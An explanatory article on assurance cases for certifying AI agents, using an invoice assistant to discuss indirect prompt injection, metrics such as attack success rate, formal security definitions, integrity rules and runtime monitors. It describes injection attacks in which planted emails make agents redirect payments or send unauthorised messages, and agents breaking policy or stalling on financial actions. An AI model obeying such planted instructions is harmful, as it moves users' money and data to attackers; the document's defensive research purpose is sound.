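# Assurance cases for certifying AI agents on task performance and security

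## Background: AI agents, injected instructions and assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has stated properties in a stated environment. Engineers have written such cases for nuclear reactors, warships and railways for decades, mostly to show that the system is safe enough to run. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps. An assurance case for an agent has the more everyday purpose of showing buyers, before they give it real work, that it completes its task and keeps to that task when an attacker has hidden instructions in the material it reads. A useful certificate must cover both properties, because each is easy to achieve without the other. An agent can resist every attacker by doing nothing, and it can finish many tasks by following every instruction it meets, including the attacker's.

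### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model produces either a final answer or a request to call one of the tools with particular inputs. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer.

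Many agents also have a memory and a planning component. Guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies lists both alongside the model, the tools and the outside data sources. It distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI because agents act without continuous human intervention, whereas a person reads a chatbot's output and decides what to do about it.

Consider an invoice assistant. It reads suppliers' emails, which are untrusted, since anyone can send one. It checks an order database, which is trusted. It schedules each due payment to the supplier's account on file, and it reports to its user. One pass through a morning's work might go like this:

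1. The user asks the assistant to deal with this week's invoices.
2. The model calls the email tool, and the program adds the text of the new emails to what the model has in front of it.
3. The model calls the order database, which returns the amount due and the account on file for each order.
4. The model calls the payment tool once for each payment that is due.
5. The model writes a short report for the user.

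Suppose an attacker sends an email telling the assistant to pay a different account. Step 2 puts that instruction in the same text as the user's request. If the tool call in step 4 then uses the attacker's account number, the money goes to the attacker, and the report in step 5 may look normal.

The planted sentence is an injected instruction, and the attack is usually called prompt injection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In the direct form, a malicious user types in the text. In the indirect form, the text comes from an outside source and the user is an innocent victim. The invoice attack is indirect, since the text arrives by email from an attacker who has no direct access to the assistant and needs only its address.

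Attacks of this kind work on real products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. The attacker put an email in the user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. The attack therefore caused a forbidden action and left the task undone. OpenAI counts sending money among the possible effects of such attacks. It trained a new version of the agent against them, but expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

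The emails have also become harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 example reported by outside researchers. It reads like a dull follow-up about restructuring materials, but a few lines claim that the reader's assistant is fully authorized to submit employee details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI compares such messages to the social engineering that fraudsters use on human staff, and reports that filters designed to classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss them.

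### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The problem stems from how the program builds the model's input. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model call as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt with the task, d is the data and ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. Joining them does not prevent d from containing its own instructions.

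Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the database treats the input only as a value. This fix does not carry over to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to keep code and data apart, but natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, arguing that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the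 next token, so prompt injection may never have a fix as clean as the one for SQL injection.

Developers put tags around the user's message and around tool results, and they train the model to give tool results less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such tags as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) provides good evidence for that view. It gave the first quantitative measure of how well models separate instructions from data, and none of the nine models it tested had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Rewording the prompt, optimizing it and fine-tuning the model all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and was still very useful.

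Those models are now old, but a later experiment suggests why the labels are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained them on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The probes classified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85 percent probability under the correct tags, 83 percent with all tags removed, and 85 percent with the entire conversation tagged as user text. The style of the text determined the result, and the tags made almost no difference. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker's success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least role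 confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. This second result is a correlation and comes from models that have since been surpassed, but it is consistent with the first.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) proved in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that nobody can guarantee, within the model itself, that better training will close the gap completely. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best guesser is still wrong 1 percent of the time. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because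 the word "pay" becomes the same list of numbers whether the user or the attacker wrote it. Deeper in the network, where each word's representation has absorbed its context, the proof assumes overlap instead of deriving it, though the probe results make that assumption believable.

The other two steps of the proof are that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects the next tool call, and that finite training cannot certify the model's behavior over the infinitely many ways of encoding the same content.

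This theorem is about consistency. The property it concerns, which Pant and colleagues call Semantic-Faithful Control, requires that decisions such as authorizing a tool call stay the same when someone merely re-encodes the untrusted text. An invoice assistant that paid the attacker every time, whatever the email's encoding, would satisfy that requirement. A model that ignores a planted instruction in plain English is not guaranteed to ignore the same instruction in disguise. The theorem does not quantify how often attacks succeed, and successful attacks could be very rare in practice. It also exempts systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides what the tools may do, and much of the argument for a well-designed agent depends on that exemption.

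Firm guarantees are possible outside the model, but evidence about the model itself comes mostly from measurement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists a precise definition of instruction-data separation among the open research questions, and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. Whoever decides whether the invoice assistant may handle real money must combine design facts, test results and assumptions of quite different strengths, as safety engineers have long done.

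### Where assurance cases came from

Early safety laws prescribed specific precautions. In 1862, a pumping engine's beam broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two outlets. Rushby (2015) recounts this history in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* and points out that rules based on past accidents do little to anticipate new kinds of failure, which matters more as systems become less like their predecessors.

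The alternative developed in the British nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957. Designers wrote a narrative explaining why their plant was safe, and legislation made this compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued more generally that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. This approach gained support after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and another on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75 percent. There is no comparison group for this fall, and whether safety cases themselves make systems safer remains in dispute.

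Other industries followed. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, cites the Clapham rail disaster along with Piper Alpha as a reason for the change, and quotes a British defence standard that required a reasoned justification for safety-related software. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) report in *Safety Cases* that new British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before certification. Civil aviation has moved less. DO-178C, the 2011 revision of its guidelines for airborne software, still consists of objectives to meet, 71 for the most critical software, but it mentions an assurance case as one way for a manufacturer to justify an alternative method.

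Early safety cases often had no explicit argument. Engineers began to require one in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computerized shutdown system. They had no good way to fit a computer into their safety case, so they asked for an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Even then, most arguments were buried in prose. Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, saw cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost no explanation of what the analysis was supposed to show. He wrote that evidence is unexplained without an argument, just as an argument is unfounded without evidence.

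Researchers at the University of York developed a way to present safety arguments as diagrams. They first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument directly to industrial cases, but their industrial partners needed to present the reasoning at several levels of detail, according to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. The researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking down software requirements, and Kelly's doctoral work set out the resulting notation in 1998. By 2013 it was being used in railways, medical devices and air traffic control, and the makers of a leading software tool reported that 75 percent of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

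Engineers replaced the word "safety" with "assurance" when they wanted to argue for other properties, such as security, in the same way. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) adopts a definition under which an assurance case shows that a system will "operate as intended" for a defined application in a defined environment. This breadth is useful for an agent, because operating as intended includes both paying the right invoices and preventing the attacker's email from having any effect.

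An assurance case is weaker than a proof. Rushby calls most such arguments inductive, meaning that true premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Some doubt always remains, and a well-made case shows readers which parts of the argument are uncertain.

### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is the most common way to draw an assurance case, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The current definition is version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A small piece of a case for the invoice assistant, with the diagram flattened into text, could run as follows:

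- Goal G1: Every payment that the invoice assistant schedules goes to the account on file for that supplier.
- Strategy S1: Argue over each tool through which the assistant can move money.
- Goal G2: The payment tool rejects any account other than the one on file for the supplier.
- Solution Sn1: Test log of the payment tool.

A goal is a claim. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence calls for each goal to be a single unambiguous statement that is either true or false, which rules out goals like "payment security". A strategy describes how the argument breaks a goal into smaller ones. A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. The writer keeps dividing goals until evidence can support each one directly.

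*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists three further elements. Context defines how to read a goal or strategy. Here it would define "account on file" as the entry in the order database. An assumption is something the argument takes as true. Adelard, the consultancy behind the rival notation, describes it as a proposition with no support in this argument, perhaps because another party has to deal with it. The fragment must assume that outsiders cannot change the accounts in the order database. If an attacker can edit them, G1 may be true and the money still goes to the attacker. A justification explains why a claim or strategy is acceptable. For S1, it might be that the assistant holds no bank credentials and can move money only through its tools.

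Even this small fragment has an obvious gap. An assistant that schedules no payments at all satisfies G1.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is Adelard's alternative to GSN and has fewer parts. G1 and G2 become claims, the test log becomes evidence, and S1 becomes an argument, which should include the reason it is valid. Rushby finds the two notations similar apart from their shapes, the direction of their arrows and, more importantly, their emphasis. GSN emphasizes the overall structure, and a writer can connect a goal to its subgoals without writing down a strategy. CAE places more emphasis on justifying each step. Rushby prefers to have the step spelled out, since two readers may otherwise supply different reasons for it.

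His example of a bad step is arguing that an airplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, when some dangers arise from how the parts work together. CAE therefore attaches a side-warrant to such a step, stating the conditions under which the division is sound. For the invoice assistant, the side-warrant would have to establish that the list of money-moving tools is complete and that no combination of tools opens a route that none of them opens alone. Either notation can support a good case, but for an agent whose tools interact, CAE's practice of justifying each step seems worth adopting even in a GSN diagram.

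### A benchmark score, an assurance case and a certificate

People who buy or regulate agents often treat these three as interchangeable. Suppose testers run the invoice assistant on a fixed set of 1,000 planted emails, and it pays the wrong account ten times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, is 1 percent. This is a benchmark score, and it describes only how that version of the assistant handled those emails.

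The score is useful, but a real attacker can write an email that is not among the benchmark's 1,000. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers routinely reached 100 percent success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A benchmark also doesn't test conditions its designers left out, such as an attacker who can write to the order database.

An assurance case can use the score as one piece of evidence. It must also explain what the score supports, why the test emails resemble those the assistant will receive, and what happens in runs where the model follows the attacker's instructions. If the payment tool rejects unknown accounts, for example, the model could fail ten times without losing a payment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise describes assurance as more than a collection of tests or documents, because it includes the argument for why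 they support the claim.

A certificate is an independent body's statement that named claims hold for a named deployment, under stated assumptions and for a stated time. The deployment is the whole system, meaning the model together with its prompt, policies, tools, permissions and environment. If the payment tool changes, for example, the certificate no longer covers the system. In aviation, the roles are divided between the regulator and the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides which regulations apply to a new aircraft type, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, and the agency decides whether to certify. An authority can also certify against a list of objectives without requiring an assurance case, as it does for airborne software. That works in aviation partly because the list is backed by decades of flight experience. Agents have no such record,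 and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners still describe the relevant standards as immature.

### Safety cases reach AI

Safety arguments for machine learning predate the current generation of models, and Habli and colleagues mention argument patterns from 2019. Developers and governments adopted the idea for the most capable general-purpose models in 2024. That year AISI, the British government institute now called the AI Security Institute, announced a program of safety case sketches and pointed to two companies with related plans. Anthropic's policy for a future level of capability included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's included a safety case that a red team, testers acting as attackers, would try to break.

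Most of this early work concerned dangerous capabilities. AISI planned to focus its sketches on loss of control and autonomy in models more advanced than any at the time, and acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for such models. Later work often addressed the same kinds of threats. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 framework for manipulation attacks by misaligned AI. For the models of 2024, AISI considered it sufficient to argue that a model would not cause a particular severe harm because tests showed it lacked the capability to do so.

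That argument does not work for the invoice assistant, because its job requires it to schedule payments. The same tool call that pays a supplier could also pay a thief. The assurance case therefore has to show both that the assistant makes the right payments and that an attacker's email cannot cause it to misuse that ability.

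## Stating the claim: the task is done and injected instructions have no forbidden effect

A usable top-level claim in an assurance case names the exact system, gives a test for a finished task, and lists the effects that an attacker's instructions, injected through an email for example, must never have. "The invoice assistant works and is secure" is too vague, because two honest assessors could watch the same run and disagree about whether it was true. The forbidden effects are the hardest part to specify. Researchers have proposed several definitions of resistance to injected instructions, and under some of them, an assistant that sends money to a thief would still count as resistant.

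### The system the claim is about

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, writes a deployment as a tuple, or ordered list of parts: Σ = (M, P, S, T, Π, E). For the invoice assistant, the parts could be:

- M, the language model and its settings: one fixed version of the model.
- P, the prompt: the developer's standing instructions.
- S, the policy and procedure documents: the company's rules on when a payment is due.
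- T, the tools: the email reader, the order lookup and the payment tool.
- Π, the permissions: the assistant may read the order database and schedule payments, but may not edit supplier records.
- E, the environment: the inbox, the database, the bank, the user and the mix of invoices that arrive.

The environment E includes the user and the mix of tasks. A firm with forty regular suppliers is a different environment from one that hears from new suppliers every day, so a claim that holds at one may fail at the other. Adding a runtime monitor, a trusted program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call, creates a new deployment, just as changing a tool does, and Huang gives it a separate symbol.

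Runs(Σ) is the set of all finished runs that the deployment can produce, and D is a stated probability distribution over them. "The assistant never pays an unknown account" applies to every run in Runs(Σ), so a single bad run refutes it. "The assistant finishes its work on 98 percent of mornings" is a claim about D, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which mornings D covers, which a folder of recorded runs does not do.

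### Separate tests for completion and security

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines both halves of the claim in a form that a program can check. An execution is *useful* if U(E_k) is true, where E_k is the state of the environment after the last tool call and U is a condition describing the intended outcome. An execution is *conformant* if its trace (the ordered record of every tool call with its inputs and result) satisfies all the written specifications. Each call must also meet its tool's preconditions, such as a positive payment amount.

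For the invoice assistant, U could require that the payment queue holds one payment for each invoice due, with the right amount and the account on file, and that the report to the user matches the queue. Some invoices should go unpaid because no order matches them, so U has to count leaving them unpaid as correct. It is also better to leave extra payments out of U, so that a payment to the attacker counts only as a security failure and not also as a task failure.

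Judging security requires the whole trace because the final state doesn't record how the assistant reached it. An assistant could email the supplier list to a stranger and then schedule every payment correctly, and the payment queue would look normal. Huang found a similar case in a set of published telecom runs. The agent read that a line's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, against the rules, and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

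Agents often complete a task while breaking a rule, even when nobody is attacking. In a study by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 ran without guardrails on 43 long tasks involving files and documents. It reached the intended outcome in 30.2 percent of them and broke no rule in 55.8 percent, but did both in only 11.6 percent. If the two had been independent, it would have done both in about 17 percent. The separate rates therefore cannot replace a count of runs that pass both tests. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) reports a similar gap for three older web agents, which broke at least one policy in roughly 38 percent of the tasks they completed.

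An agent that does nothing still passes the security test. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure. *RAISED* (2026) warns that a model that stops calling tools reaches a low attack success rate without doing its work. In a milder case, *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The experiments therefore used a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act.

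A monitor can prevent the attacker's payment even if an assistant obeys everything it reads. But the monitor cannot ensure that the suppliers get paid because, as Huang observes, refusing calls cannot make an action happen.

### Four ways a run can end

Two yes-or-no tests sort every attacked run into one of four outcomes. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) sorted runs of simulated kitchen robots this way in *When Prompts Control Robots*, and their labels also apply to invoices.

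| Outcome | Are the due payments right? | Did the attacker get a forbidden effect? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection resisted | Yes | No | The assistant pays every supplier and ignores the planted instruction. |
| Both completed | Yes | Yes | It pays every supplier and also sends $5,000 to the attacker. |
| Full hijack | No | Yes | It sends a supplier's money to the attacker's account. |
| Denial of service | No | No | It believes a planted message that an order is in dispute and holds back the payment. |

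Only the first outcome satisfies the joint claim, which requires completion and injection resistance in the same run.

The last row is easy to miss because holding back a payment moves no money and discloses nothing, so it doesn't violate a security requirement about payments and secrets. The supplier still goes unpaid, which may be the goal of an attacker who wants to hurt a competitor. A badly designed safeguard can even help the attacker. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the approval permits one message of any content. An injected instruction makes the agent send a different message first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the user's reply. An invoice assistant with a limit of one payment per day would have the same weakness.

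The label "denial of service" also covers runs that would have failed without any attack. Nagaraja and colleagues dropped two of their candidate tasks because the robots' success rates without an attack were 10 percent and zero, too low to separate the effect of an injection from the difficulty of the task. Researchers studying attacks need that separation, but a buyer's supplier goes unpaid either way, so the certificate should count both kinds of run as failures.

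### From single runs to rates

Most published figures on prompt injection use three measures from a 2024 benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated workplaces in which an agent works through a user's task while an attacker's instruction waits in something it will read. In the banking tasks, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the injected instruction tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. One piece of code checks whether the agent did the user's task and another checks whether the attacker's goal came about. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge, since a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They then report:

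- *Benign utility*: the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack*: the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects.
- *Targeted attack success rate*: the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Debenedetti and colleagues interpret utility under attack as a form of robustness to denial of service. They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This is perhaps because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence.

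As defined, utility under attack comes close to the joint claim because it rules out side effects. In practice, the check on the user's task can pass in a run where the attacker also succeeds. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses a later version of the benchmark with 949 pairs of user task and attack, notes that the measures are not mutually exclusive. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report utility under attack of 50.0 percent and an attack success rate of 57.7 percent for GPT-4o with no defense. These add up to 107.7 percent, so the user's task and the attacker's must both have been completed in at least 7.7 percent of the runs.

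Multiplying the averages doesn't show how often an assistant finishes its task and resists the attack in the same run. *CorrGRPO* (2026) defines a "joint accuracy" as (1 − attack success rate) × (benign utility + utility under attack) / 2. Suppose two assistants each score 50 percent on all three measures, which gives both a joint accuracy of 25 percent. If one finishes its task under attack only when the attacker succeeds, none of its attacked runs is acceptable. Half of the other's attacked runs are acceptable if it finishes only when the attacker fails.

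The right calculation is simpler and gives the fraction of tasks that the agent completed while keeping to the policy. *ST-WebAgentBench* already uses this measure and calls it Completion under Policy. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) writes it as (1/N) Σ Cᵢ × Pᵢ, where N is the number of tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and Pᵢ is 1 if it kept to the policy on that task. For the invoice assistant, Pᵢ would be 1 if the run had no forbidden effect.

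The claim should say which effects the owner of the assistant forbids, because tests of "attack success" can miss forbidden effects or count harmless ones. The strict criterion in *Render Before Reading* counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal with the required inputs. An assistant that misread the attacker's account number and paid a stranger would pass that test, even though the money would still be lost. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench, another test suite, counts any call to one of the attacker's tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

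### Choosing a definition of resistance

Two of Dongol's small example agents are useful for comparing definitions. In *Meeting Reply*, Alice has authorized her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails only the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys, although the attacker could have obtained the same information by requesting a meeting. In *Reset Code*, the agent can also see a private reset code. The attacker tells it by email to include the code, and the agent obeys, revealing a secret that no genuine request would have produced.

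Defining a secure agent as one that **never obeys an injected instruction** does not separate harmless lapses from serious ones, since both agents fail. The definition also forbids ordinary work if "injected" means only that the instruction came from outside. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F, which a cooking assistant should follow. Similarly, a supplier may ask for a reference number on its payment. The definition would also be difficult to check, because an assessor would have to know which text caused each action, and Siu and colleagues regard that as an open problem in understanding how models work.

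**Noninterference**, a classical definition from computer security, avoids the question of causes. It requires that two runs that differ only in their secret data look the same to an outside observer. *Reset Code* violates this requirement, as it should. But *Meeting Reply* also violates it, even without an injection, because its job is to send out calendar data. An invoice assistant violates it too if a supplier might be the attacker, because every payment reveals something about the order database to the supplier, even if only the amount owed.

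**Relative security** compares the agent with a version of itself that cannot be hijacked. Dongol adapted the idea from research on processor flaws such as Spectre, where a chip leaks data by running instructions ahead of time. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The definition has two steps:

1. Two runs *leak* a pair of secrets, s₁ and s₂, if one run contains s₁ and the other s₂, the attacker does the same things in both, and the attacker sees different results. The attacker can then tell the two secrets apart.
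2. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets that it leaks, the reference agent also leaks that pair when it starts with the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent different emails.

*Meeting Reply* passes because the reference agent can be sent different emails. The injected instruction makes the agent reveal the calendar, but a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal it too. No email makes the reference agent reveal the reset code, so *Reset Code* fails. These results match most people's intuition about the two cases, and nobody has to write a separate policy on what each task may disclose.

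One drawback of relative security is that it uses the reference agent's behavior as the policy, so it limits only what an injection adds and accepts whatever the plan already gives away. Dongol partly addresses this with a theorem that any limit on what the reference agent discloses also applies to a relatively secure agent, so an assessor can check the limit on the simpler reference agent. Whether an agent counts as secure also depends on what the attacker can observe. One of Dongol's agents is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages and their order, but leaks information to one who also sees their timing.

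The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose the plan has the agent answer an outsider's guesses at a secret with only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes it send the whole secret. This agent counts as relatively secure because, for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them under the plan. Dongol offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's emails may depend on what the attacker did but not on the secret. The agent in this example fails the stricter version, so that version is the better choice for a certificate.

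Relative security also needs a plan that a trusted component fixes before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the invoice assistant's model chooses each tool call as it goes along, as in the basic agent loop, a reference agent has no plan to follow and the definition does not apply. The developer can redesign the assistant around a fixed plan, which also allows proofs such as Dongol's theorem about withdrawing tools before an injected instruction can use them. Otherwise, the certificate needs a written list of what the assistant may disclose and to whom.

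Siu and colleagues instead judge each action in its context, using **four contextual properties** that cover more than leaks. *Task alignment* means the run as a whole still pursues an objective the user is entitled to set. *Action alignment* means the particular action serves that objective. *Source authorization* means the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user. *Data isolation* means information flows only where permissions allow. The framework assumes ideal judges to decide whether these properties hold, which real systems can only approximate.

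*Reset Code* fails these tests because sending the code does not serve the task. *Meeting Reply* probably fails too, because Alice authorized replies to people who request meetings and this sender did not. These tests differ from relative security because Dongol asks what the attacker gained, whereas Siu and colleagues ask whether anyone authorized the action. The difference hardly matters for a calendar that any stranger could have requested, but it matters a great deal for a payment.

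### The wrong account needs its own requirement

Suppose the attacker's email tells the invoice assistant to pay $5,000 to a named account, and the assistant does. In two runs with the same email but different data in the order database, the attacker receives $5,000 both times, so the payment leaks nothing about the data and does not violate relative security. Dongol says explicitly that hijacking without a leak is out of scope. If the email had instead asked for whatever the company owed a particular supplier, the payment would have leaked that amount, and the agent would have failed only because of that leak.

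| Definition | *Meeting Reply* | *Reset Code* | $5,000 to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never obeys an injected instruction | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Noninterference | Insecure | Insecure | Secure, if the attacker sees only this payment |
| Relative security | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| Four contextual properties | Probably insecure | Insecure | Depends on the judge |

The last cell is uncertain because the text and the formula differ in the paper by Siu and colleagues. In their example, a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it reads an instruction on the recipe website to use a particular payment method. In the text, this is a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, even though completing the purchase serves the task. The formula, however, accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task.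 Since the formula already requires every action to serve the task, the condition on sources can never fail by itself, and the payment method is allowed. An email that poses as an invoice could exploit the same flaw. Paying invoices is the assistant's job, so a lenient judge might accept the payment regardless of who supplied the account number.

It is safer to write the requirement directly as an integrity rule, one that protects actions from improper influence. He and colleagues provide a model. One of their airline rules requires the amount of every refund to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. For the invoice assistant, the rule would be:

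∀ c: Pay. ∃ c′: LookUpOrder. c′ ≺ c ∧ c.order = c′.order ∧ c.account = c′.account ∧ c.amount = c′.amount

In words, every payment c must come after a database lookup c′ for the same order that returned the same account and amount. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". The airline rule requires only that the refund amount depend on the lookup, so a value computed from both the database and an email could satisfy it. Account numbers should match exactly, so equality is the better test. A second rule should forbid paying the same order twice.

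Because the rule doesn't mention attackers or instructions, it applies equally to an email that orders the assistant to use a new account and to one that merely announces that the supplier's bank details have changed. Nobody has to work out why the model chose an account, and a monitor can check the rule before each payment goes out. But the rule still depends on the order database being correct, and as Huang notes, recorded facts can be false.

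*RAISED* proposes a broader alternative that covers both wrong and missed payments. The defended model should behave on the attacked material just as the undefended model does on the clean material. This is a sensible goal for training but too weak as a certified claim, because an assistant that already made mistakes on clean emails could meet this standard and still make those mistakes.

With these pieces in place, the joint claim for the invoice assistant can take this form:

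For every a in A, Pr(U and S | a) ≥ 1 − ε

A is the set of actions available to the attacker, including doing nothing, so the claim also covers mornings without an attack. U is the completion test on the final state. S is true if no payment in the run breaks the integrity rules and no outsider learns more than the disclosure requirement allows. The probability is over runs of the named deployment when the attacker takes action a and the rest of the morning's work is drawn from D. ε is the maximum failure rate allowed under the certificate.

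The claim needs the words "for every" because a real attacker can pick the worst email and use it every day, so an average over the emails testers happened to write could understate the failure rate. The choice of A matters just as much, because the claim could never hold if A allowed the attacker to delete the inbox. If a monitor enforces the payment rules in every run, ε only has to cover missed work and forbidden disclosures. Without a monitor, assessors usually have separate failure rates for completion and security, and their sum is an upper limit on the rate at which at least one fails.

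## Environmental assumptions on which the certificate depends

The integrity rule for the invoice assistant compares each payment with what the order database returned, so it cannot detect a wrong entry in the database. A certificate for the assistant therefore depends on environmental assumptions, which are assumptions about conditions outside the agent, such as who can edit a supplier's account number.

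### From a specification to a requirement

Software engineers worked out the logic of such assumptions in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defined a requirement as a condition on the environment, which he distinguished from the machine to be built. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* teaches these terms from a paper that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in the same year, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Their framework connects the terms through domain knowledge, meaning facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does:

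specification, domain knowledge ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on the left are enough to prove the one on the right. For the invoice assistant, they could be:

- Specification: the assistant schedules one payment for each invoice due, using the account and amount that the order database returns.
- Domain knowledge: the account on file belongs to the supplier, and the bank carries out scheduled payments.
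- Requirement: each supplier receives the money it is owed.

A tester can check the specification from the record of tool calls. The requirement concerns other companies' bank balances, which testers don't observe when they test the assistant, so the argument must use the domain knowledge to show that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement. Zave later wrote that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". This fairly describes what the buyer wants here, since the firm cares about tool calls only as a way to get suppliers paid.

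### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers who design systems from many components write the same idea as an assume-guarantee contract. The contract has an assumption A about the component's environment and a guarantee G about the component. If ⟦M⟧ is the set of behaviors that component M can produce, M meets the contract when

⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where Ā is the set of behaviors that violate the assumption. Every behavior must either satisfy the guarantee or occur in an environment that has broken its side of the contract.

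Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, applied such contracts to agents in a system called ContrAgent. They divide the facts a monitor can observe into two sets. V_ag contains facts that the agent's actions determine, such as which tool it calls and with what inputs. V_env contains facts that the environment determines, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The assumption φ_A may mention only facts in V_env, while the guarantee φ_G may mention facts in both sets. Both are formulas in a temporal logic with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A session satisfies the contract if its trace satisfies φ_A → φ_G.

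A contract for the invoice assistant could assume that every order lookup returns exactly one account number in a valid format. Its guarantee could be the integrity rule for payments. As the assistant works, ContrAgent gives the contract one of three values:

- *Idle*: the assumption has failed, and nothing later in the run can repair it.
- *Fail*: the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
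- *Active*: neither has happened yet.

From this, the operator can tell whether to fix the agent or its environment. ContrAgent blocks the offending event in both cases, but blocking a tool's result does not undo what the tool has already done. A contract can also require a later action. If the guarantee is that a confirmation follows every refund, the contract stays active while the confirmation is pending and fails if the session ends without one.

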